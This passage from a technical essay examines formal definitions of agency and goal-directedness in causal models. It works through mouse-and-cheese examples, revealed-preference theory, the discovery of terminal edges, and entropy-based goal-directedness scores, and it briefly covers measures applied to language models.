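Comparing whole explanations of the behaviour is more reasonable, so constant utility has to come with an account of how the mouse breaks its ties. For the cheese-seeking mouse, this could be a list of its choices. With four settings, the list is four words long, hardly longer than a description of the cheese utility. With 1,000 settings, it is 1,000 words long, while the cheese utility still takes one line. For the clockwork mouse, "it is indifferent and goes right" is about as short as "it wants to go right", and "it goes right" is shorter than both. This agrees with the intuition that only the cheese-seeking mouse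 is pursuing something.

A shorter description of the ties, though, is that the cheese-seeking mouse is indifferent and breaks them in favour of whichever choice makes the cheese more likely. This is only slightly longer than saying that the mouse wants the cheese, as Armstrong and Mindermann's results on complexity would lead us to expect, so simplicity barely favours the direct description. But little now depends on which description we choose, because the tie-breaking rule also refers to the cheese, and all of the predictions come from that rule rather than from the constant utility.

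### The same problem in consumer theory

Economists long ago dealt with the problem that a constant utility function fits any behaviour. Suppose an economist records what a consumer buys at various prices and asks whether the purchases maximise a stable preference. Without a further condition, the answer is always yes, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles of goods might buy anything.

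In 1967, Sydney Afriat found exactly which finite sets of purchases pass a more demanding test. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) gives a modern statement of the result, in which the preference must be locally non-satiated, meaning that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the consumer strictly prefers. A constant utility fails this condition at every bundle.

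A small example shows how the condition rules out some behaviour. On Monday, apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, and a consumer buys one apple and two pears for £5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the consumer buys two apples and one pear, also for £5. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only £4 on Monday. With the spare £1, the consumer could have bought something slightly better than Tuesday's bundle, so Monday's bundle must be strictly better than Tuesday's. But Monday's bundle would also have cost £4 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's must be strictly better than Monday's. No locally non-satiated preference fits both purchases, although constant utility does.

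Polisson and Renou stress that the preference must also stay the same across observations. If it could change between them, the contradiction would disappear. This requirement corresponds to the rule that the mouse's utility cannot depend on p or q.

Passing the test does not identify the preference. Afriat's theorem shows that if any locally non-satiated preference fits the data, then so does a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave (roughly, one that never favours extremes over mixtures). Purchases at fixed prices can therefore never show that a consumer favours extremes over mixtures. Paul Samuelson had already described the parts of a consumer's tastes that do so as "shrouded in eternal darkness" in 1950.

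Passing does not always mean much either. If only the consumer's income changes and prices stay fixed, a richer day's bundle always costs more than the consumer could spend on a poorer day. No contradiction like the one above can then arise, so everyone passes. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) describe the problem as telling a triumph for economic theory from a test so weak that "almost anything goes". They use a measure of predictive success that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, and find that it can radically change how well the theory appears to do.

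Selten's measure is the share of observations that fit a theory minus the share of possible behaviour that the theory permits. For the cheese-seeking mouse, "it wants the cheese" scores 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, and "it has some utility over its position and the cheese, without ties" scores 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Constant utility permits every behaviour, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0 for any mouse. But the measure cannot distinguish a goal from a restated policy, because "it goes right" also scores 0.94 for the clockwork mouse.

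### Utilities over whole histories

The same question arises for the argument that very capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds, among other faults, that the argument's conclusion would not let us predict anything about what such systems will do.

He gives the example of someone who pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. They end up where they started, three pennies poorer. These trades can still maximise utility if outcomes are distinguished by when they happen. The person may prefer a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third, so preferences that look irrational need not be. More generally, a utility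 function that rewards the acts themselves will fit whatever the system does.

Rohin Shah had earlier made a similar objection, using utilities assigned to whole histories of the world, including the system's own actions. AI Impacts replied that the arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The two positions are compatible because Shah's objection is about which utilities fit a given pattern of behaviour, while the reply is about how systems change over time. Constant and act-based utilities fit any behaviour, whether or not systems become more goal-directed. Bales similarly concludes that the risk of exploitation may push systems some way towards maximising expected utility.

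Another reply is that the arguments were only ever about systems that care about outcomes, such as money or lives saved. With that restriction, expected utility theory does exclude some behaviour. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Writing u for the utility of each amount in millions, the first preference requires

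0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and the second requires the opposite. No utility that depends only on money can give both strict preferences. If it may also depend on the day, and the two choices happen on different days, then some utility can.

Bales concludes that anyone who wants to make an informative claim must restrict the utilities and have reason to think the restriction holds for the systems in question. He suggests that such reasons could come from evidence about current training methods or from arguments that successful systems will tend to have simple utilities. Either way, the argument loses its main attraction, which was that it seemed to need very few assumptions.

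He adds that we must also restrict the probabilities. Otherwise, a clockwork mouse could count as a cheese-seeker, because we could suppose it is certain that the floor is dry and the cheese is on the right. The definition used by Jørgensen and colleagues avoids this problem because it calculates expected utility from the actual values of p and q, not from what the mouse might believe.

### Rocks that run programs

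A dispute in the philosophy of computation raises the question of whether it helps to consider what a system would have done. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Take a machine that alternates between states A and B for seven minutes, starting with A. A rock changes slightly all the time, so it is never in the same physical condition twice. If we call its conditions in the odd minutes A and those in the even minutes B, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the machine.

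David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a machine's description also covers what would happen in circumstances that never arise. If the machine had started in state B, it would have moved to A. Putnam's labels apply only to the seven minutes that occurred, so they give no reason to think that the rock would have done the same. Chalmers also found that this requirement is not enough, because a rock with a reliable clock and a dial with many positions can still implement any automaton that takes no input. He therefore required the machine's states to have several parts, and the matching parts of the physical object to affect one another in the right way.

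A utility fitted to a single setting is much like Putnam's labels, and Jørgensen and colleagues' requirement that it fit every setting plays the same role as Chalmers's first reply. A constant utility fits any number of settings, so excluding it requires restricting the utility, as consumer theory does, or placing a further condition on the behaviour.

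## The requirement that behaviour differ between interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues place their further condition on the behaviour. A non-trivial agent must respond rationally to a utility function, as before, and must also behave differently in at least two settings. In symbols, a variable S is a non-trivial agent relative to a rationality relation R and a utility U if

F(c) ∈ R(c) for every setting c, and

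P_{c,F(c)}(S | direct causes of S) ≠ P_{c′,F(c′)}(S | direct causes of S) for some pair of settings c and c′.

P_{c,F(c)} is the interventional distribution that results when all the other mechanisms are set to c and S responds with the policy F(c). The top line repeats the definition of an agent. The line below it is the difference requirement, which a single pair of settings is enough to meet.

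### Why the definition compares conditional distributions

A thermostat switches on a heater whenever the morning temperature in a room is below 20 degrees. This happens on 90 per cent of mornings in a cold climate and 10 per cent in a warm one. Changing the climate from cold to warm would make the heater run far less often, although the thermostat would be following the same rule. The definition therefore concerns what S does given its direct causes. In both climates, the probability of heating is 1 on mornings below 20 degrees and 0 on other mornings, so the thermostat does not meet the difference requirement. Kenton and colleagues also treat a thermostat as a system that does not adapt. If someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold.

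Raw behaviour can also mislead by staying the same when the rule behind it changes. A device that heats the room on the colder half of mornings in any climate runs half the time in all of them. But if the median morning is 12 degrees in a cold climate and 22 in a warm one, the device stays off on a 15-degree morning in the cold climate and turns on at the same temperature in the warm one. This change of rule shows up only in the distribution of its behaviour conditional on temperature.

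The comparison also has to be between interventions. A survey might find that thermostats come on at 22 degrees in cold countries and at 18 in warm ones because different firms supply them. The conditional distributions would then differ between countries even though no thermostat had responded to the climate. The definition concerns what one thermostat would do if someone changed the climate around it and held the other mechanisms fixed.

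Hammond and colleagues point out that a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. In a climate where no morning is below 20 degrees, for example, the thermostat's probability of heating on a cold morning is undefined. The natural convention is to compare the two settings only in circumstances that can arise in both.

### What the requirement excludes

A variable S has an independent mechanism if there is one policy s such that F(c) = s in every setting. Such a variable cannot be a non-trivial agent. Given its direct causes, S depends only on its policy and its own noise term, which is independent of the other noise terms. If the policy is always s, the distribution of S given its direct causes is therefore the same in every setting.

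The proof does not depend on utility, so it holds whatever utility we choose. The clockwork mouse goes right in every setting, so it is not a non-trivial agent, even if a utility of 1 for going right makes this its only best response. The same is true of the stone, even with a utility that rewards being exactly the size it is. A mouse whose spring sends it right with probability 0.7 in every setting is not a non-trivial agent either, because chance variation between runs is not a difference between settings. With constant utility, the example had three agents. Only the cheese-seeking mouse still qualifies, because the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese change only under direct intervention in this model.

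The requirement excludes slightly more than the independent mechanisms, because a mechanism can change without changing the distribution it produces. If a neural network controls the mouse, swapping two of its internal units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the policy. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which an output equals an input bit when a fair coin lands heads and the opposite bit when it lands tails. With the coin held fixed, changing the input always changes the output, but across tosses the output is 1 half the time whatever the input is. Similarly, a mouse that went right on heads in some settings and right on tails in others would be responding to its surroundings, but the requirement would exclude it because it would go right half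 the time in every setting.

### A copied coin

The difference requirement does not constrain utility, and every variable is already a best-responding agent if its utility is constant. So any variable whose behaviour responds to another mechanism is a non-trivial agent with constant utility, whatever the reason for the response.

Suppose a foundry casts a copy, S, of a bent coin, W. The two coins have the same shape and therefore the same probability of landing heads. If someone reshapes W before the casting so that its probability of heads falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the probability for S falls as well. S therefore meets the difference requirement. It also maximises a constant utility, so it is a non-trivial agent under the definition.

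Could some more interesting utility explain the copy? If utility depends only on how the two coins land, none can. Let a be the gain from the copy's landing heads instead of tails when the original lands heads, and b the same gain when the original lands tails. If the original lands heads with probability w, heads on the copy is worth wa + (1 − w)b more than tails on average. A random choice is a best response only when this difference is zero, so

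0.9a + 0.1b = 0 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0,

which together give a = b = 0. Every utility that fits the copy is indifferent to how it lands.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. The copy's landing affects nothing else in the model, so its probability must change for some reason other than its effects. The definition of a non-trivial agent requires only that behaviour change, for any reason.

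The difference requirement also leaves the choice of utility open. Three of the six utilities tested in the four settings fitted the cheese-seeking mouse: getting the cheese, the cheese being on the right, and the constant. All three still fit, and the mouse is a non-trivial agent relative to each. The requirement tests the variable, so it does not remove constant utility from the list. The test is also easy to pass. Of the 16 patterns open to a mouse that never randomises, it excludes only always left and always right.

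The same limitation appears in work on living systems. LuValle and colleagues randomly intervene on one part of a simulated system and measure how much information about the intervention reaches another part. When the receiving part is deterministic and has two possible states, this measure is one bit if the intervention changes its state and zero if not, which is close to the difference requirement. They then construct controllers with identical information profiles but opposite outcomes in a regulation task. Similarly, a helmsman who steers against every gust responds as strongly to the wind as one who steers with it.

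### Optimisers that never need to change

Some variables fail the difference requirement even though they optimise something. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. A player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r, so defecting is always better, by 1 + r. A player who works out the best response in every setting will always defect, and so has an independent mechanism.

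The best policy can also stay the same because the agent already observes the information it needs. A driver who wants to cross a junction quickly and safely stops on red and goes on green. If someone changes the share of time the light is red, the driver stops more or less often but has no reason to change this rule. If the light counts as a direct cause of the driver's choice, the driver is in the same position as the thermostat.

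Whether these exclusions are mistakes depends on what one expects of the definition. Within the model, the calculating player behaves exactly like a machine built to defect, so a condition on behaviour must admit both or exclude both. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude both, but only from the non-trivial agents, and the player still counts as an agent relative to best response and its own payoff. Calling an agent "trivial" therefore means that its behaviour gives no evidence of adaptation, not that it is not calculating.

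Other researchers exclude such cases for a similar reason. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The proof assumes "domain dependence", meaning that a policy optimal under one of two environment distributions is not optimal under the other. Without this assumption, adapting would be trivial, and we could infer nothing from an agent's success about what it had learned. LuValle and colleagues likewise claim that regulation needs information about a challenge only when, among other things, different challenges require different responses.

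### A condition on the utility

Domain dependence suggests a stricter condition, one that concerns the utility as well as the variable. Require that there be two settings whose best-response sets have no policy in common:

R(c) ∩ R(c′) = ∅.

The use of this no-overlap condition as a test for agents is unpublished, as are the results about it below. Both follow from the definitions of Jørgensen and colleagues.

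A variable that responds rationally to such a utility has to adapt. Its policy F(c) is in R(c) and F(c′) is in R(c′), and these sets share no policies, so F(c) and F(c′) differ. They also produce different behaviour, because if they gave the same conditional distribution, their expected utilities would be equal in every setting. Each would then be a best response in both c and c′, which the condition rules out.

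The two policies must differ in some circumstance that can arise in both settings. If they agreed in all such circumstances, a policy that followed F(c) in the circumstances that can arise in c and F(c′) in the rest would be a best response in both settings, assuming the variable could have that policy. The gap that zero probabilities left in the difference requirement therefore does not matter here.

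A constant utility can never meet the no-overlap condition, because it makes every policy a best response in every setting. A utility that depends only on things S cannot affect fails for the same reason. The copied coin fails with every utility that fits it. The cheese-seeking mouse passes with the utility of getting the cheese, because when q = 0.9, its only best response is to go right at p = 0.75 and left at p = 0.25.

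Requiring only that the best-response sets differ would be too weak. Suppose p stays at 0.75 while q is either 0.5 or 0.9. When q is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to find cheese on either side, so every policy is a best response. When q is 0.9, going right is the only best response. The sets differ, but both contain "always go right", so the clockwork mouse would count as a cheese-seeker without ever adapting. Hammond and colleagues use this weaker comparison for another purpose, to decide whether a causal graph needs an arrow from some mechanism to a policy.

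The no-overlap condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a mouse chooses among three boxes in three settings. A different box is empty in each setting, and the other two hold equal amounts of cheese. Any two settings share a best response, the box that is full in both, so no pair of settings meets the condition. But no box is full in all three, so a mouse that always finds cheese must still adapt. It is enough to require that no single policy be a best response in every setting. No weaker condition would force adaptation, because if one policy were best in every setting, a variable that always followed it would be an agent with that utility and would never change.

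The rationality relation can have the same effect if it breaks ties in a fixed order, as Kenton and colleagues assume. Each R(c) then contains only one policy, so any non-trivial agent has two settings with no permitted policy in common. The copied coin and the cheese-seeking mouse no longer count as agents with constant utility. However, many real optimisers would violate this assumption about ties. For example, a shopper who picks either of two identical tins violates it but is no less of an agent.

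Tolerance for error has the opposite effect. If the relation permits every policy within ε of the best, the sets grow and begin to overlap. In the four settings, the no-overlap condition holds for the cheese utility only when ε is below 0.2, where a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin starts to count as a cheese-seeker.

### Utilities made to measure

The no-overlap condition rules out indifference, but it cannot rule out a utility constructed to fit the behaviour. For example, one mouse goes right in three of the settings and left in the fourth, where p = 0.25 and q = 0.1. Under the utility made up for it earlier, going right is better by 8 points in those three settings and worse by 8 in the fourth, so the best-response sets for the three have no policy in common with the set for the fourth. This utility therefore meets the condition, just as the love of cheese does.

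| Variable | Utility | Responds rationally | Behaviour differs | Two best-response sets do not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwork mouse | Going right | yes | no | no |
| Copied coin | Constant | yes | yes | no |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Constant | yes | yes | no |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Getting the cheese | yes | yes | yes |
| Player in the prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff | yes | no | no |
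| Mouse that goes left only at p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | Made to measure | yes | yes | yes |

With other settings, the condition does exclude some adaptive behaviour. A mouse that goes right when p is 0.2, left when p is 0.5 and right again when p is 0.8, with q fixed, is a non-trivial agent with constant utility. But any utility that fits this pattern and depends only on the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese leaves the mouse indifferent between left and right at all three values of p, so no such utility meets the no-overlap condition.

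Even this result depends on what the utility can take into account. If the object variables include a dial that shows p, a utility can reward a different choice at each reading, which makes each of the mouse's choices the only best response. The condition then holds again, even if the mouse cannot see the dial. If utilities can depend on everything, including a record of the setting, then every deterministic pattern of adaptation has a utility that fits it. No condition on best-response sets can exclude such utilities, so excluding them requires a direct restriction on which utilities are allowed.

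### Which settings count as possible

The definition lets a setting combine any values of the other mechanisms, but the modeller decides which values each mechanism can have. Suppose the model allows p to vary only between 0.6 and 0.9 and q only between 0.7 and 0.95. Going right is then the best response in every setting, so the cheese-seeking mouse and the clockwork mouse behave identically, and both count as trivial agents that want the cheese. If the model also allows q to be 0.1, the cheese-seeking mouse goes left in those settings and becomes a non-trivial agent, while the clockwork mouse still goes right and no longer counts as an agent with that utility. Adding settings can only make the difference requirement easier to meet and a given utility harder to fit to the behaviour.

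The player in the prisoner's dilemma can change status in the same way. While the payments are fixed, no policy of the other player gives a reason to cooperate. But if the model includes the money each player receives as an object variable whose mechanism someone can alter, cooperating pays better under some setting of that mechanism. A player who wants money would cooperate under that setting, and a machine built to defect would not.

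Kenton and colleagues use the strongest form of this approach. To prove that their method finds exactly the right agents, they assume that interventions can make each variable any deterministic function of its direct causes. An experimenter with that power can always give an agent a reason to change its behaviour, by making its utility variable copy its choice and then reversing the connection. Few real experimenters can intervene so freely. For example, nobody can make a firm's customers buy more whenever the price goes up.

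A broad range of settings also has a drawback, because it may include changes that affect a variable for uninteresting reasons. The stone has an independent mechanism as long as nothing in the model alters its size. But if one setting fills the pipe with acid, and the stone's size depends on this through its mechanism, the stone shrinks in that setting and counts as a non-trivial agent with constant utility. The no-overlap condition gives a more sensible answer. If the utility is for reducing the flow, a wide pipe and a narrow one require stones of different sizes, but the stone's size does not change with the pipe's width.

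### What an experiment can establish

The two parts of the definition need different kinds of evidence. The difference requirement is met if behaviour differs between at least one pair of settings, so finding one such pair is enough. Suppose a mouse goes right in ten runs out of ten at q = 0.9 and left in ten out of ten at q = 0.1. If it had the same probability r of going right in both settings, and the runs were independent, the probability of this result would be r¹⁰(1 − r)¹⁰. That is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so these twenty runs are strong evidence against a fixed policy.

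No number of runs can establish that a mouse's behaviour never differs between interventions. An experimenter who tries q at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will miss a change of direction that happens only when q is below 0.03. Small differences are hard to detect even in the settings tested. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 0.5 to 0.6 in the probability of going right, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experimenter needs nearly 400 runs in each setting. Detecting a change from 0.5 to 0.51 takes about 39,000. A mouse that is able to adapt may also behave the same because it hasn't noticed that anything changed. Kenton and colleagues say that, to detect a decision, someone must carry out the interventions in a way the agent's policy can respond to.

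By contrast, the claim that the mouse responds rationally to a given utility covers every setting, so one clear failure refutes it and no finite number of successes proves it. An experiment can therefore refute the claim that the mouse is a non-trivial agent that wants the cheese, but cannot prove it. If the utility is constant, the mouse is provably rational, and the experimenter only has to find a difference in behaviour between interventions. An experiment can then confirm that the mouse is a non-trivial agent with that utility, but can never refute it. The no-overlap condition needs no experiment, since anyone who knows the possible values of p and q can check it by calculation.

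All of this assumes that the experimenter has carried out the intended intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue between Omar, who has measured two quantities A and B, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. He does something that makes B equal to 5, and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When a later attempt gives the predicted result, she takes it as confirmation. The paper proves that if an action counts as an intervention whenever its results match the model's description of that intervention, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test.

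The same excuse can be made about the mouse. If it turns left after someone moves the cheese, a sceptic can say that the experimenter's hand frightened it, which would be an intervention on the mouse's policy and not a new setting. If it keeps going right, someone convinced that it wants the cheese can say that the smell of the old cheese lingered, so the move never took place. Either reply might be true. An experimenter can test them, for example by reaching into the maze without moving anything, but only after agreeing what counts as changing only q. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald hold that experiments falsify causal models only relative to such assumptions, which protocols and background knowledge usually supply unstated.

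Background knowledge also explains why people are confident that the stone would stay the same size in any pipe. They know what stones are made of, and that knowledge applies even in settings that no one has tested.

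## Three other tests: terminal edges, predictive scores and comparison with a device

The copied coin counts as a non-trivial agent because the difference requirement does not depend on why a variable's behaviour changes. Kenton and colleagues' test does consider the reason. Their algorithm searches for variables that adapt because of their effects, and also finds the variables they adapt in order to influence. Two other tests measure how well predictions based on a goal match behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues compare these predictions with random guessing, while Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare them with predictions from a description that mentions no goal.

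### Terminal edges

The algorithm first finds which variables depend directly on which. For each pair, an experimenter intervenes to hold all other variables fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an edge, or arrow, from the one varied to the other. In the mouse's world, this gives edges from D to X and from X to U.

The same procedure applies to mechanisms. In the four settings, the cheese-seeking mouse changes direction when only p changes, so there is an edge from X̃ to D̃. It also changes direction when only q changes, so there is an edge from Ũ to D̃. Neither the ice nor the distribution of the cheese responds to any other mechanism.

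The algorithm then looks for terminal edges. An edge from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has cut W's effects on other variables.
- Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ after the experimenter has cut V's own effects on other variables.

If a response passes the upper condition, W matters for its own sake, not only for what it leads to. If it passes the lower one, V responds because of its effects. To cut an effect, the experimenter changes a mechanism so that the affected variable ignores its causes. The system can adapt to this change because it is made to a mechanism.

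In the mouse example, we can make both cuts by setting p and q to 0.5. When p is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to end up on either square whichever way it goes, so D no longer affects X. When q is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to find cheese on either square, so X no longer affects U.

The edge from Ũ to D̃ is terminal. The mouse's response to q passes the upper condition automatically, because U has no effects to cut. If the experimenter sets p to 0.5, the mouse cannot affect whether it gets the cheese, and it stops responding to q. The edge from X̃ to D̃ is not terminal, because once q is 0.5 the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is. The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. It therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, while X matters only as a means.

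The clockwork mouse and the stone have no edges into their mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no decision in either. The copied coin has one, because its shape responds to the shape of the original. But the copy's landing has no effects to cut, so the response can never disappear. The edge is therefore not terminal, and the algorithm excludes the copy.

Such copies also occur in real systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views. The recommender would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. If engineers fit the prediction to past data, however, its mechanism depends on how people actually react to recommended content. Like the copied coin, the prediction is not a decision. But the recommender adapts to the prediction, so its policy depends indirectly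 on how its content changes people's opinions. In an earlier analysis, researchers had judged the design safe from a graph that left out the mechanisms.

The edges show which variable a system's goal concerns, but not whether the goal is to increase or decrease that variable. A mouse that always chose the option less likely to lead to the cheese would have the same edges as the cheese-seeking mouse.

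### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the true causal structure, decisions and utilities of a system of agents, and also which of them belong to the same agent. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. If each decision is linked to the utilities of its agent that it affects without passing through another of that agent's utilities, every connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each.
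2. Under any interventions on mechanisms, every agent plays a best response in every situation in which it has to decide.
3. Each agent ranks its policies in a fixed order and, when several are equally good, picks the one that comes first.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make each variable any deterministic function of its direct causes.

Assumptions 1, 2, 3 and 5 together ensure that the algorithm finds every decision. Each decision affects some utility of its agent (Assumption 1). The experimenter can reverse that effect (Assumption 5), and the agent will then change its policy (Assumption 2).

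The algorithm also relies on Assumption 1 to group decisions into agents. If a person and a robot share a utility, which violates this assumption, the algorithm treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

Assumption 3 matters because the second condition for a terminal edge always creates ties. Once the experimenter has cut a decision's effects, every policy is equally good, but the algorithm requires the agent to stop responding. Suppose a cheese-seeking mouse instead turns towards the likelier side whenever p is 0.5. This doesn't reduce its chance of getting the cheese, so it is still playing a best response in every setting. But it keeps responding to q after the cut, so the edge from Ũ to D̃ is not terminal and the algorithm finds no agent.

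Assumption 4 guarantees that the algorithm never mistakes something else for a decision, but it nearly assumes that conclusion. Suppose a foundry's casting machine copies the original coin only while a cable connects the copy to a counter, and otherwise makes fair coins. The copy's shape responds to the original, and the response disappears when the counter no longer depends on the copy, so the edge is terminal. The algorithm would label the copy a decision made for the sake of how the original lands, which the copy cannot affect. Assumption 4 rules this case out but gives an experimenter no way to recognise it.

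Without these assumptions, Kenton and colleagues claim only that the algorithm finds a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough to adapt to, and if the experimenter can change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to. The algorithm may also label other variables as decisions.

### Scoring a goal against random guessing

The algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott and colleagues measure degrees of goal-directedness. They use a utility function to predict behaviour and compare these predictions with a baseline in which every action is equally likely.

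Since an agent may be competent or clumsy, they consider every level of expected utility that the system could attain. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy that attains it, on the principle that a prediction should assume no more than it has to. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π*(a) = exp(κ EU(a)) / Σ exp(κ EU(a′)),

where κ corresponds to 1/λ in the noisy-choice model, but may also be zero, which makes all actions equally likely, or negative, which favours worse actions. The score of a policy π that chooses among k actions is

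max over π* of E_π[ log π*(a) − log(1/k) ].

For several decisions, the terms add up.

In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and heads for it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The candidate policies head for the cheese with probability e^κ/(e^κ + e^−κ), which equals 0.8 when κ is log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. Any other κ gives a lower result, such as 0.15 if the probability were 0.9. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

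Choosing the best κ also makes the units of utility irrelevant. With κ fixed at 1, the predicted probability that the mouse heads for the cheese would be 0.88. Doubling the utilities would raise this to 0.98, even though the goal is the same.

Every system scores zero for a constant utility. All policies have the same expected utility, so the only prediction is the most random policy, which chooses every action equally often. That prediction is never better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues use the same argument to prove that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect.

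Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that zero is then also the highest score available. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as cheese-directed as any other behaviour. In a second case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the theorem covers this case, since the mouse's choice arguably does affect where it goes. But the definition gives zero whenever all policies have the same expected utility, so the score is still zero. A score of zero means that behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which is the right answer for both mazes. It does not prove that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

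Utilities that reward the act itself are more troublesome. The clockwork mouse always goes right, which is the unique best policy if going right has utility 1, so it scores the full 0.69. Under strict best response, a mouse whose spring sends it right with probability 0.7 fits only a utility that makes it indifferent. On this test, it scores 0.08 for the goal of going right. More generally, the logarithm of any noisy policy is a utility that predicts that policy exactly. If utilities may depend on actions, a system's highest possible score therefore measures only how far its behaviour is from random.

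### One setting or several

A high score can also be accidental. In the first of the four settings, where p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, going right is the best way to get the cheese. The clockwork mouse goes right, so it scores 0.69 for cheese, the same as the cheese-seeking mouse. In the second setting, going right is the worst choice, but the clockwork mouse still scores 0.69 because a negative κ predicts the worst choice perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving worse-than-random performance a negative sign.

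They also suggest scoring behaviour under interventions, but leave that to later work. If we treat the setting as something the mouse can observe, make all four settings equally likely, and require the same κ throughout, the cheese-seeking mouse still scores 0.69. For the clockwork mouse, any κ that makes going right more likely in two settings makes it less likely by the same amount in the other two, so the best choice is κ = 0 and the score is zero. This calculation and those below for the two mice, the stone and the coin apply the published formulas to new cases.

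The copied coin is harder to exclude. Suppose its goal is to land the same way as the original. When the original lands heads with probability 0.9, heads on the copy has a 0.9 chance of matching and tails has a 0.1 chance. With a suitable κ, the predicted probability of heads on the copy is then 0.9. If the original is reshaped to land heads with probability 0.1, the same κ gives a predicted probability of 0.1. Both predictions are exactly right, and the score is 0.37.

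A coin that maximised matches would always land on the original's more likely side and match it 90 per cent of the time. The copy matches only 82 per cent of the time, so strict best response rules out matching as its goal. Under a model that allows for errors, the shortfall counts as noise and the goal is not ruled out. If the utility is not allowed to depend on how the copy itself lands, the score is zero, because the copy does not affect the original.

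### Experiments on the score

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without stepping off the cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. They scored policies that usually took the best action but sometimes acted at random. They calculated one score using the true reward and another using the utility over positions that best predicted the behaviour, which they searched for with a neural network.

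| Share of random actions | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as behaviour becomes random. The gap between them is large, probably because the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more utility. But these policies took random actions as often beside the cliff as elsewhere, and a utility chosen to fit them can penalise the cliff less.

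In another experiment, the policy was always optimal, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose to 18.9. They explain the overall fall by noting that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The best utility function the search found scored between 32 and 36 throughout, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal and so looked as if it was pursuing a narrower one. With one goal square, the search reached only 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8. The method guarantees only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the search missed the right utility function.

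### Measures for language models

Later studies of language models have used related measures instead of this score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that comparing behaviour with optimal behaviour confuses a lack of effort with a lack of ability. Their measure is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

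One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with some error each time. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm on average but it reached only 16.5 cm, it would score 0.75. To estimate that skill, the researchers asked the model only to measure a single block.

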